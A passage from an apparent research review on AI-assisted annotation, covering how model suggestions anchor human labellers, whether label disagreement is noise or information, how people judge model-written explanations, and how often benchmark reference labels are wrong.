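| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning reduced agreement with the model by only 2 points. Analysts also worked fastest with the warning, although more careful checking would probably have slowed them down. But practice could explain the higher speed, because everyone worked unaided first, then with suggestions, and finally with the warning. In a separate analysis of the time spent on the topic lists, neither form of assistance saved a statistically significant amount of time.

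The topic lists are weaker evidence of anchoring than Akter and colleagues imply. They compared each pair's list with eight topics that the model had proposed. The unaided pair's 15 topics included 4 of the model's, and the assisted pair's 8 included 3. The model's topics made up a larger share of the assisted pair's list (38%, compared with 27%), but the assisted pair kept fewer of them than the unaided pair found on its own. The pair with the warning kept the most, with 7 of its 11 topics matching the model's. With two people per group, personal taste could easily explain all of these differences.

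They also found no significant difference in how often analysts assigned each of the 13 final topics with and without suggestions. But suggestions could still have changed the labels of individual passages without changing the totals. The totals were also imprecise. For academic assessments, which unaided analysts found in about 20% of passages, the data were compatible with a true change of 10 percentage points in either direction. A study with that much uncertainty could easily miss a change in a common topic as large as the one in the crowdworkers' labels, where "Basing decisions on data" rose by 7.5 points, from 2% to 9.5% of excerpts.

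### Agreeing on boundaries and agreeing on meaning

Suggestions may affect some parts of a label more than others. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked events in surveillance-style videos, deciding when each event started and ended, what it was and whether it was normal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five on which a program had already proposed events, and the researchers balanced the order of the two conditions.

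Annotators were 23% faster with the proposals and agreed with one another more. Most of the added agreement seems to have been about timing. The spread in where they marked the end of the same event fell by over 40%, while the variety of event labels, measured as entropy, was almost unchanged at 1.17 against 1.18. Annotators accepted only 24% of the proposed segments unchanged and relabelled half of all proposed segments.

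*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) found that when one expert labelled the same text repeatedly, the boundaries between segments stayed stable but the labels varied. This suggests that dividing text involves less interpretation than labelling it, so standardising the division carries less risk. If the same were true of reasoning traces, a model could safely divide them into steps while people decided what each step does.

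The evidence that the video labels kept their variety is weak. Gutiérrez and colleagues calculated entropy from all the labels that annotators gave across a whole video, so a video in which a fight follows ten minutes of ordinary shopping has varied labels even if every annotator agrees. The measure therefore mixes disagreement between people with variety in the video, and disagreement could fall without much change in the total. Annotators deleted none of the proposed segments, and Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that people who edit a suggestion can still be anchored by it. They also warn that their study was too small to rule out subtle effects on meaning.

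The program's proposals may also have been poor enough that people had to think for themselves. GPT-4's themes, by contrast, were usually at least plausible, and crowdworkers rated them on average between "somewhat" and "overall" helpful. On a subjective task, a plausible suggestion may be more dangerous than a poor one, because it gives people no reason to consider another answer.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

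Whether it is a problem for a model's suggestions to make people agree more depends on why they disagreed. One tradition treats disagreement as noise. A dataset builder collects several labels for each item, keeps the majority label and discards the rest as mistakes. On this view, if five people label an excerpt in five ways, the instructions or the people need improving, and a suggestion that brings them into agreement helps in the same way as better training.

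This view is easy to defend for some of the variation. Crowdworkers misclick, misread instructions and forget themes, and at least some of their wrong answers to the easy test questions must have been mistakes rather than thoughtful alternative readings. A model applies the same definition all day. If most disagreement is of this kind, using the model's suggestions removes a lot of noise from the data and loses little useful information.

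In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) take a milder position. They want a model to remove errors from subjective labels, such as the emotions or moral values in a text, without removing legitimate differences. They count a label as reasonable if someone who would have chosen a different label can still accept a line of reasoning that leads to it. Under this definition, 0.2 and 0.7 could both be reasonable scores for the ticket trace.

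A language model is less likely to copy a label that it rates as implausible, and one method uses this tendency to find doubtful labels. Researchers put a text and its existing label among the examples in the prompt, then ask the model to label the same text. If the model gives a different label even though it could copy the existing one, they treat the existing label as suspect and replace it. In tests on emotion labels, the stronger models copied the dataset's labels much more often than random ones. When the prompt contained a random label, their answers were closer to the original label than to the random one.

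Chochlakis and colleagues also found that models rejected majority labels more often than the labels of individual annotators. This counts against treating the majority label as the truth and individual labels as noisy versions of it. When a text can have several emotions, voting on each one separately can produce a combination that no single reader would have chosen. Still, the method relies on what the model rates as plausible. The model can accept a reading other than the one it would produce, but it could mistake a reading that is rare in its training data for an error.

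The opposing view is that much of the disagreement is information. Plank named it "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022). The term covers cases where people really disagree, where the judgement is subjective or where more than one answer is plausible. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further and argue that datasets should preserve this variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it reflects the range of human values. They cite an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain errors.

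One of their examples is close to a reasoning label. A hundred people read that "technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside", and judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said that it does, 17 said that it might or might not, and 1 said that the statements conflict. The 17 could be right, since something that is generally true of technology need not be true of electronics. But if a project picked five people at random from such a group, the majority would say "follows" about 96% of the time, and the published label would not show that 18 of the 100 readers disagreed.

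A dataset builder who wants a single label can still keep a record of how annotators disagreed. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank point to courts, which issue one binding judgment and publish the dissenting opinions with it. A dataset builder can similarly release each annotator's labels along with the majority label. HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings of AI answers, at first included only average scores and later added the individual ones.

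Releasing every individual label reveals disagreement only if people labeled independently. If Schroeder and colleagues had released every label from the people who saw GPT-4's tags, readers would have found broad agreement on many themes and had no way of knowing that people working without the tags were divided. Disagreement hidden by a vote can be recovered from the individual labels, but a model's suggestions can prevent people from disagreeing in the first place.

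Even if the two sides differ about the value of variation, they should be able to agree that a suggestion pulls both careless slips and considered readings towards the model's answer. Someone who thinks most disagreement is noise can welcome that pull only if they also believe the model's answer is near the centre of what careful people would say. The theme experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since only 40% of GPT-4's tags had majority support from the unassisted crowd.

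### Telling ambiguity from error

The dispute would be easier to settle if researchers could tell whether a disagreement comes from an error or from different legitimate readings. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably.

One approach is to examine the reasons given for a label. *Council of LLMs* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) looked at sentences that models had labelled as propaganda and people had not, and sorted the models' explanations into three groups. Some were defensible, such as the explanation that "What could possibly go wrong at Norwich?" casts doubt on the outcome. Others applied a definition too literally, such as one that treated the phrase "as a firearms expert" as a propagandistic appeal to authority. The rest failed completely. In one of these, a model labelled an offer of free updates from a website called Freedom Outpost as emotionally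 loaded language because of the word "freedom".

The examples are instructive, but the sorting is itself a subjective labelling task. Sharma and colleagues count name-calling as a defensible label for "The unfortunate Dowden suffers from memory loss", but many readers would probably call it a mistake. A fluent explanation may also sway whoever does the sorting, as the AI's reasoning and judgement swayed raters in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study.

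Another approach is to ask the same person to label the same step again a month later. Repeating the label suggests a settled view, but changing it is not necessarily noise. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* treats an expert's changing labels as evidence of interpretation. Someone who sees two good readings of a step may choose one today and the other next month without being careless.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, offer a calculation. They assume that if a task is ambiguous, capable people will get it "wrong" too. After establishing reference labels, they give the model's instructions to two new annotators and compare both the model's and the people's answers with the reference. They tested this on four tasks from education, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said. All four had ordered labels,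 so the researchers could separate near misses from larger errors:

- A boundary error is one level away from the reference label.
- A conceptual error is two or more levels away.

For each type, let *h* be the share of items on which people make that error and *m* the share on which the model does. The method divides the model's errors into a part that comes from the task and a part that comes from the model:

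$$\text{task} = \frac{h}{h+m}\,m \qquad\qquad \text{model} = \frac{m}{h+m}\,m$$

Suppose people make boundary errors on 10% of items and the model makes them on 40%. The formula attributes a fifth of the model's errors (8% of all items) to the task and the rest (32% of all items) to the model.

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with the much newer GPT-5 and found that GPT-5 made fewer errors of its own, while errors due to the task changed by less than 1 percentage point on every dataset. Better prompts had a similar effect. They conclude that errors due to the task set a limit that improving the model cannot overcome, and that researchers can estimate this limit cheaply before paying for a better model.

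The formula itself produces much of this pattern. In the example, suppose a better model makes boundary errors on 30% of items instead of 40%. The task's part falls from 8% to 7.5%, and the model's part falls from 32% to 22.5%. The task's part changes very little as long as the model makes many more errors than people do, so nearly all of the improvement appears in the model's part, whatever caused it. The stable estimates are therefore weak evidence that the method has found the real ambiguity in a task.

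The method also compares only how often people and the model make errors, not whether they make them on the same items. If people get items 1 to 10 wrong and the model gets items 11 to 50 wrong, they share no errors, yet the formula still attributes a fifth of the model's errors to the task. Counting the items on which both differ from the reference label in the same way would be a more direct test. Even then, a shared difference could mean that the item is ambiguous, that the instructions mislead everyone or that the reference label is wrong.

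The distinction between small and large errors has better support. The two annotators ranked the four tasks by how blurred the boundaries between labels felt and by how hard it was to tell distant labels apart, and their rankings matched the kinds of errors they had made. The distinction is useful when revising instructions, because blurred boundaries call for more examples of borderline cases, while confusion between distant labels suggests that the definition itself needs work.

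Xu, Liu and colleagues have tested the method only on ordered labels, and it needs a reference label that counts as correct. It could be tried on scores for how convincing a trace is, if someone were willing to treat one score as correct. It can't yet be applied to the functions of steps, because they have no order. Planning, for example, is no closer to reasoning than to restatement. The two blind labels are the most informative record for the midpoint-formula sentence that divided Lee and colleagues' annotators. If both annotators had first seen the same suggestion, their disagreement might never have been recorded.

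## What happens when the label is a written explanation?

A checker who doubts a proposed step number or function has a short list of alternatives to compare it with. A written explanation has no such list, so the checker can only decide whether the text is good enough. Suppose that two annotators both mark step 3 of the ticket trace as the first wrong step, and each explains why:

- "Twelve times eight is 96, not 92."
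- "Every ticket costs £8, so the total must be a multiple of 8, and 92 is not."

Both explanations are true and point to the right step. The first gives the correct total, while the second proves that the total can't be £92 but doesn't work it out. Most checkers would accept either, but few would have written the second. Accepting an explanation is a weaker endorsement than writing one, because acceptance means only that the checker found nothing seriously wrong.

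An explanation can also be sound even if neither the model nor the checker used it to reach their conclusion. If a model proposes the argument about multiples, a checker who multiplied 12 by 8 may well approve it. The dataset then contains a reason that the checker approved but never used. The model may not have used it either, since it could have found the error in some other way and produced the argument afterwards.

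### Accepting, writing and having a reason

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) recorded both the explanations annotators wrote and the ones they would accept. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false or left the matter open, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

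In one pair, the first sentence states that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second states that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5." The same annotator reread this explanation and rejected it, since the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

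More often, colleagues rejected an explanation that its author still accepted. Authors rejected 221 of their own explanations, while at least two of the other three annotators rejected 332, so this happened at least 111 times.

People can defend a choice they never made, so even an explanation that someone wrote personally may not give the real reason for their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI answers, and on 200 trials the researchers swapped the answer they had picked for the one they had rejected. Participants reported only 9% of the swaps, though some of those who reported nothing gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have partly noticed.

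Researchers call a model's explanation plausible if people find it convincing or would have given it themselves, and faithful if it reflects what led the model to its decision. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) tested both properties on rationales made of highlighted words. It measured plausibility by comparing models' highlights with people's, and faithfulness by changing words in the text to see how much the decision depended on them. On English film reviews, agreement with people was mostly moderate (kappas between 0.4 and 0.6), and the words the models highlighted did matter to their decisions.

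Highlighted words suit this test because a researcher can remove them from the input. Researchers are still developing ways to test whether free-text explanations are faithful. People's highlights are also an uncertain standard on harder material. When three annotators marked the evidence for and against claims about climate change, they agreed with an average kappa of only 0.36.

### Turning authors into judges

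Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, made an early case for having people judge explanations instead of writing them. Crowdworkers had written the existing collections of explanations, and the quality was uneven. To explain why applying for a job results in being employed, one wrote "being employed applying for job".

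The researchers gave GPT-3 a question, its correct answer and some examples of good explanations that they had written themselves, then had it explain the answer. It wrote five explanations for each question. Three crowdworkers marked each one as acceptable or unacceptable, which produced about 19,000 judgements for each of two tasks, and the researchers trained a smaller model on these judgements to pick the best of the five. Other judgements compared GPT-3's explanations directly with the crowdworkers':

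| Human collection | Prefer GPT-3, unfiltered | Prefer GPT-3, filtered | Prefer the person, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (common sense) | 78.9% | 93.5% | 2.9% |
| ECQA (common sense) | 45.7% | 70.1% | 19.9% |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 40.7% | 43.2% | 49.9% |

The rest were ties. Filtering helped a lot on the common-sense questions but hardly at all on the sentence pairs, for which GPT-3 often produced no good explanation. All three crowdworkers accepted at least one of the five explanations for 79.5% of the common-sense questions, but for only 51.2% of the sentence pairs.

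The judges did not agree closely. For acceptability, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.34 on the common-sense questions and 0.39 on the sentence pairs. In the filtered comparison with ECQA it was 0.05, so agreement on which explanation was better for a given question was barely above chance. GPT-3's overall lead in that comparison shows a general preference, but we can't tell from it which questions GPT-3 did better on.

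Acceptability also had little to do with whether an explanation told the reader anything new. Its correlation with new information was 0.05, compared with 0.22 for support for the label and 0.31 for grammar. When the researchers trained a filter on the explanations alone, it chose a unanimously accepted explanation for 47.3% of the common-sense questions. The figure was 30.6% for random choice and 59.9% for the full filter, so the explanation alone accounted for more than half of the improvement over random choice. Explanations often repeat parts of the question, so this filter could have used information about the question as well as the quality of the writing. But the result suggests that a well-written explanation has a good chance of passing whatever its content.

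Wiegreffe and colleagues always gave GPT-3 the correct answer to explain, because in pilot studies they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. A model that labels reasoning traces explains its own label, which may be wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that GPT-3 could explain answers it had not chosen about as well as those it had. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the label is correct, and may be unrelated to how the model chose the label.

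### Explanations by people, models and both

A model can also edit explanations that people have written. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,015 images with outcomes that don't seem to fit them. Half of the pairs match an odd-looking image with an ordinary outcome, such as a blackened banana and someone enjoying banana bread. The rest match an ordinary-looking image with an odd outcome, such as a backpack on a bench and an arrest. Graduate students wrote explanations for 299 of the pairs. GPT-4o wrote its own for all of them, and also edited the students' explanations to make them clearer and more specific.

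GPT-4o then rated how specific each explanation was on a scale from 1 to 5. Lengths here are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Written by | Average specificity | Rated 4 or 5 | Length, odd images | Length, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.29 | 20.8% | 32.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 3.46 | 55.3% | 25.1 | 44.5 |
| People, edited by GPT-4o | 3.63 | 68.9% | 50.7 | 44.6 |

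Son and colleagues conclude that the edited explanations are the best of the three. But GPT-4o was rating explanations it had written or edited alongside others it had no part in, and models tend to rate their own output more highly. The edited explanations were also much longer than the originals, so the ratings may mostly reflect the added detail.

More detail does not always make an explanation better. To explain the arrest, one annotator wrote that someone had put illegal drugs in the backpack while its owner was in the restroom. Nothing in the picture supports this specific explanation, but it is acceptable because the task asks for a story that would make the outcome likely. A reasoning label has to be true, so a more specific guess about how the model arrived at 92 would be better only if the trace supported it.

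Son and colleagues also write that people offer a broader range of perspectives than GPT-4o, and that editing preserves this diversity. They measured diversity by the variety of words and short phrases. For the odd images, people's explanations were more varied than GPT-4o's, and the edited ones were the most varied. For the ordinary images, GPT-4o's explanations were at least as varied as the edited ones and much more varied than people's. In both cases, the ranking for variety closely follows the one for length, so the measure may mostly reflect how much each source wrote. It also can't distinguish ten reasons from one reason worded ten ways.

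A separate study with human raters was less favourable to editing. Raters compared a person's explanation with an edited version and one that GPT-4o had written independently, and scored how similar each was to the person's in logic and quality. Over 1,000 ratings each, both averaged 3.36 out of 5. The edited version should have been closer, since it started from the person's text. The raters' instructions included an example in which a person attributed a case of food poisoning to the heat and damp in a pantry. One alternative kept that reason in more polished language, and the other gave expired food as the cause. If most pairs were like this, raters who compared the reasons should have scored the edited version much higher. They may have scored general quality instead, or the editing may often have changed the reason.

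### How a rationale changes the reader's judgement

Many annotation tools display a rationale beside the proposed label, so the checker reads an argument for the label while deciding whether to accept it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how much such arguments sway people. They took the correct answer and one wrong answer from each of 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life. GPT-4o then wrote two short rationales about each of the 200 answers, one for and one against.

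The correct answer to one question, about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, is the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote in its rationale for this answer that bedrooms are private and quiet. In its rationale against the answer, it called the bedroom "a communal space shared with others in many households".

Five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) with the supporting rationale, five with the opposing one and five with both. The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with 1,000 ratings of the same answers from an earlier study without rationales. They also had 17 language models rate everything. The table shows the average change from the ratings without rationales, combining the study's two sets of questions. The models here are the nine that OpenAI did not make:

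| Rationale shown | People, right answer | People, wrong answer | Models, right answer | Models, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.35 | +0.46 | +0.37 | +0.87 |
| Against | −1.24 | −0.47 | −1.15 | −0.46 |
| Both | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.34 | +0.26 |

OpenAI's eight models reacted more strongly to opposing rationales, which lowered their ratings of right answers by 1.72 points. Palta and colleagues suspect that these models favour text by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model.

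People rated right answers lower after reading a rationale that supported those answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. The drop is measured against an earlier study, so part of it could also be because that study's raters were more generous. Comparing supporting and opposing rationales avoids this problem, because both sets of ratings come from the new study. In that comparison, the choice of rationale moved the average rating by about 0.9 points for both right and wrong answers.

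The rationales also made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. On average, people rated right answers 1.85 points higher than wrong ones without rationales, but only 1.04 points higher when each answer had a supporting rationale. The length of a rationale barely affected how much ratings changed, so shorter rationales would probably not solve the problem.

Palta and colleagues also report a strong anchoring effect, because answers with higher initial ratings rose less or fell further. But the initial ratings came from the earlier study, so the people who read the rationales presumably had no first judgement of their own to anchor them. Chance would also produce some of this pattern, because an average of only five ratings is sometimes too high by luck, and a second set of ratings will then tend to be lower.

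Nobody in this experiment had to accept or reject a label, and a shift of half a point would not always change such a decision. But the questions were about common sense, where people should need little help from a model, so the effect may be larger on reasoning that is harder to verify. The results fit the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found among fact-checkers who saw an AI's reasoning.

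An annotation tool could therefore hide the explanation until the checker has answered, then ask separately whether the proposed label is right and whether the explanation supports it. In the ticket trace, the model's remark about the £24 discount is true but its choice of step 4 is wrong, and a single "accept" button can't record both judgments. Adding an opposing argument has a drawback, since people who read both sides rated right answers 0.70 points lower than people who read neither.

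### What a thorough check costs

Judging an explanation is usually quicker than writing one. In *VariErr NLI*, each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining the 500 sentence pairs, and about 15 hours judging all 1,933 explanations, or about 28 seconds each. Those explanations were single sentences about a pair of sentences, and explanations of technical reasoning take much longer to check.

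For *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,756 explanations from three systems that fix faulty programs and describe what was wrong. Two people with three to five years of relevant experience judged each explanation. When they disagreed or were unsure, a third, more experienced person joined the discussion. A judgement took 183 seconds on average, and the two rounds of judging took 178 hours in total. At that rate, having two people judge each of 10,000 explanations would take more than 1,000 hours in total.

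Even these figures leave out the work of diagnosing a fault from scratch, because the annotators had the original developer's fix, the bug report and the tests that had failed. Someone checking a new reasoning trace often has no correct answer to consult.

The annotators found 1,217 of the explanations (69.3%) incorrect. The rate was 57.1% for the system built on GPT-4o, and 70.7% and 87.5% for the two built on CodeLlama 13B, a much smaller model. All three systems use old models, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a checker has to read a correct explanation as carefully as an incorrect one, so better models don't necessarily make each check faster.

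The two annotators' kappa was 0.78, far above the agreement on acceptability in Wiegreffe and colleagues' study. The two studies differed in their tasks, their annotators and the question they asked. Nguyen Tung and colleagues asked whether an explanation was correct about a particular fault, which the developer's fix largely settled. In Wiegreffe and colleagues' study, each judge had to set their own standard for whether an explanation was acceptable.

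Carefully checking a written explanation can reveal errors that tests miss. One faulty program returned a piece of stored text without first checking that it existed. A repair system generated an incorrect explanation, which was that the program should not return that text at all. The explanation showed why the system's repair was wrong, but a reviewer who relied on the tests would have accepted both because the repair passed every available test.

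Nguyen Tung and colleagues also built a program to reduce this work. It creates new versions of the faulty code, some that keep the fault and some that change it, and has the same model explain how to fix each one. It then asks the model whether each new explanation also applies to the original code. If the model contradicts itself often enough, the program flags the original explanation as incorrect.

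This method caught between 50% and 72% of the incorrect explanations, depending on the repair system. For the system built on GPT-4o, it caught half of the incorrect explanations and passed 91% of the correct ones, so about 42% of the explanations it passed were wrong. It most often missed an incorrect explanation because the model consistently justified its mistake, so testing for consistency is a poor substitute for a check by someone who understands the fault.

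### One label, several reasons

Annotators may agree on a label for different reasons. In another pair from *VariErr NLI*, the first sentence describes people who made little effort to convert local inhabitants or expand their territory, despite the Jesuit presence in Asia. In the second, the Jesuit presence helped with both. All four annotators labelled this a contradiction. One mentioned only the failure to expand. Another reasoned that since they had made little effort at either, they had not helped. When the annotators later judged these explanations, the one who had mentioned only expansion was no longer sure about that explanation, but the other three accepted it.

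In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave the same label with very different explanations on about 13% of the sentence pairs. Highlighting the relevant words would not always reveal these differences. *LiTEx* (2025), which classifies explanations by type of reasoning, includes cases where people highlighted the same words but gave different reasons, as well as cases where they gave the same kind of reason but highlighted different words.

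Some differences between annotators persist from one item to the next. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to tell which of the four *VariErr NLI* annotators had produced a label and its explanation. They first converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then removed as much as they could of what came from the sentence pair. The classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single explanation, compared with 25% for guessing, and 96% of the time when the numbers were averaged over 50 explanations by the same person.

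Not all of this reflects differences in reasoning. The classifier also had the labels, and one annotator chose "neutral" more often than the others. Writing habits differed too. One person wrote the longest explanations, and another used words such as "might" most often. Still, the result shows that a set of human explanations contains information about the people who wrote them that is hard to see in any single explanation.

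A model can imitate some of these individual patterns. In *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026) trained models to write the explanation that each annotator would give. The model that came closest in meaning to the real explanations had an average similarity score of 53.4 out of 100, with averages for individual annotators ranging from 45.8 to 59.6. A model also needs examples written by the person it imitates. Chen and colleagues likewise trained their models on each annotator's own explanations, and treated other annotators' explanations as valid alternatives less typical of that person.

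If a project instead shows all its annotators the same model-written explanation, it may never collect this information, just as suggested categories can hide disagreement. When four annotators approve the explanation, they appear to share one reason, even if each would have written something different.

A shared explanation can also hide misunderstandings. Suppose a third annotator marks step 3 of the ticket trace as wrong because she thinks the model should have taken the discount off each ticket before multiplying. Her label is right but her reason is wrong, because 25% off £8 is £6, and twelve tickets at £6 also cost £72. If she writes her own explanation, the people running the project can see the mistake and correct her before she labels other traces. If she only has to approve the explanation "Twelve times eight is 96, not 92", she will probably accept it, and her approval will look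 the same as one from someone who understood the error.

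## Does checking make the labels more accurate?

Checking makes a dataset more accurate only if the checkers correct more labels than they get wrong. This is difficult when the model is accurate, because there are few wrong labels to correct and many right ones that checkers could change by mistake. Checkers also have to know the right label, and audits have found that people's own labels are often wrong.

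### The break-even point

Suppose that a share *a* of the model's labels is right. Checkers reject a share *o* of these (the overcorrection rate) and replace them with wrong labels, so *a*(1 − *o*) of all labels stay right. The model's wrong labels make up 1 − *a* of the total. Checkers accept a share *u* of them (the undercorrection rate) and overwrite the others, and each new label is right with probability *r*. The accuracy after review is therefore

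$$a(1-o) + (1-a)(1-u)\,r.$$

This is higher than *a* only if

$$(1-a)(1-u)\,r > a\,o.$$

For labels with two values, *r* is 1. With more values it can be lower, because a checker who rightly rejects "step 4" for the ticket trace might then choose step 5, which is also wrong.

Take checkers who accept 30% of wrong labels, reject 5% of right ones and always find the right replacement:

| | Model 80% right | Model 95% right |
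|---|---|---|
| Labels fixed | 14% | 3.5% |
| Labels spoiled | 4% | 4.75% |
| Accuracy after review | 90% | 93.75% |

The same people, working in the same way, raise the first model's accuracy by 10 points and lower the second's by 1.25 points. Their checking would have no net effect on the accuracy of a model that is 93.3% accurate. If only half of their replacements were right, that break-even point would fall to 87.5%.

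With an accurate model, overcorrection matters more than undercorrection. If these checkers caught every one of the 95%-accurate model's errors but still rejected 5% of its right labels, accuracy would be 95.25%. If they still missed 30% of the errors but halved their overcorrection rate to 2.5%, accuracy would be 96.1%. Telling checkers to be more suspicious could therefore make the labels less accurate.

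Real checkers can be much worse than these. In the emissions experiment, the baseline group who had to supply a value rejected about 32% of right suggestions and accepted 34% of wrong ones. Even if they replaced every wrong suggestion they rejected with the right value, people with those rates would improve a model's labels only if the model was less than 67% accurate.

A research group can estimate in a pilot which side of the break-even point it is on. It first measures *u* and *o* on items with known labels. If checkers then overwrite a share *q* of the model's labels, the share that was wrong is

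$$1-a = \frac{q-o}{1-u-o}.$$

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), an audit of image benchmarks, uses a correction of this form for its automated judges and also adjusts its human annotator's results for mistakes on control images. In the example above, checkers overwrite 8.25% of the 95%-accurate model's labels, and more than half of those overwrites replace a correct label with a wrong one. Counting every overwrite as a model error would put the model's error rate at 8.25%, but the formula gives 5%.

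### When errors cluster on hard items

The calculation assumes that each item has one true label, so it doesn't apply to scores for how convincing a trace is. It also assumes that checkers have the same error rates on every item, which is rarely true.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 traces are hard, and that a model labels 950 of the 1,000 correctly. Of its 50 wrong labels, 40 are on hard traces. Checkers miss 20% of wrong labels on easy traces and 70% on hard ones. If the researchers plant errors on randomly chosen traces, they will measure an undercorrection rate of 30%, because four out of five of those traces are easy. But checkers miss 30 of the model's own 50 errors (2 of the 10 on easy traces and 28 of the 40 on hard ones), a rate of 60%. With overcorrection still at 5%, the accuracy after review is 92.25%, instead of the 93.75% the researchers would calculate from the 30% rate.

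A better model could widen this gap if its remaining errors are ones that people also find hard to see. People may also check less carefully when they rarely find anything wrong. A group that changes its model should therefore measure the checkers' error rates again.

Overcorrection can also be concentrated on particular items. In the emissions experiment, 79% of participants rejected the correct value for BlackBerry. On an item like that, review by the same people lowers accuracy, however accurate the model is on other items. This is one reason to choose carefully which labels people review.

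### How often people's labels are wrong

All these rates depend on reference labels that somebody takes to be true, but reference labels made by people can contain many errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) found this in an audit of datasets that translate English sentences into first-order logic, a formal language in which a program can test whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

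FOLIO is a human-annotated collection. GPT-4 generated the entries in MALLS. The dataset's creators set aside 1,000 of them as human-checked, and the audit covered the first 100 of these. Brunello and colleagues included GGC for comparison, a set of students' answers to logic exercises that instructors had validated with an automatic tool.

| | FOLIO | MALLS | GGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries audited | 275 | 100 | 213 |
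| Wrong formula | 42.5% | 42% | 0% |
| Ambiguous sentence | 17.8% | 51% | 8.4% |

People checked the MALLS labels, and about two in five were still wrong. Nobody knows how many were wrong before the check, so it may have helped. Even among sentences with only one defensible reading, 35% of the FOLIO formulas and 47% of the MALLS formulas were wrong, so ambiguity doesn't explain the errors. The two auditors initially disagreed about whether a formula was correct on 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries. These disagreements make the error totals slightly uncertain but are too few to explain them.

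GGC had no errors, which suggests that an automatic check is very useful, although textbook exercises are probably easier to formalise than FOLIO's stories. A program could also have caught some of FOLIO's errors, since 10.5% of the entries had faults such as mismatched parentheses.

FOLIO also records whether each conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 of these labels, which they report as 8.4% of the dataset. The labels were thus much more reliable than the formulas meant to support them, so someone who checked only the labels would have overestimated the dataset's quality.

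Experts also make mistakes. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports this as errors in 42% of the problems. These figures count faulty problems, so some of the corrections may concern the question rather than the answer. According to systems-analysis.ru, an earlier second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess.

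People also miss errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) began with people's explanations of factual errors in model-written text. Expert annotators then worked with a language model in a further round, and the number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. If all the additions are real, the first list contained only 76% of the errors, but annotators may have accepted some false suggestions from the model.

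Audits that rely on models have a similar weakness. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recomputed the answers in a benchmark of medical calculations and found that at least 27.3% of 1,047 test labels were probably wrong. Automated agents produced the new answers, and an answer counted if a large enough majority of the agents agreed on it. The estimate would be too high if the agents shared a mistake.

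### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. Specialists supplied each problem with a solution, and the researchers turned the answers into numbers or sequences very hard to guess.

At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several problems that it had solved correctly. The researchers looked more closely, consulted the specialists, and found subtle errors in the original solutions to these problems. After the specialists corrected the errors, the model's final score was 49 out of 50. The only problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the intended solution stretched the meaning of the question.

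The model is very unlikely to have matched the corrected answers by luck. The specialists knew that a model disagreed with them, which could have influenced them. But they could redo a calculation step by step, which nobody can do with a judgement of tone.

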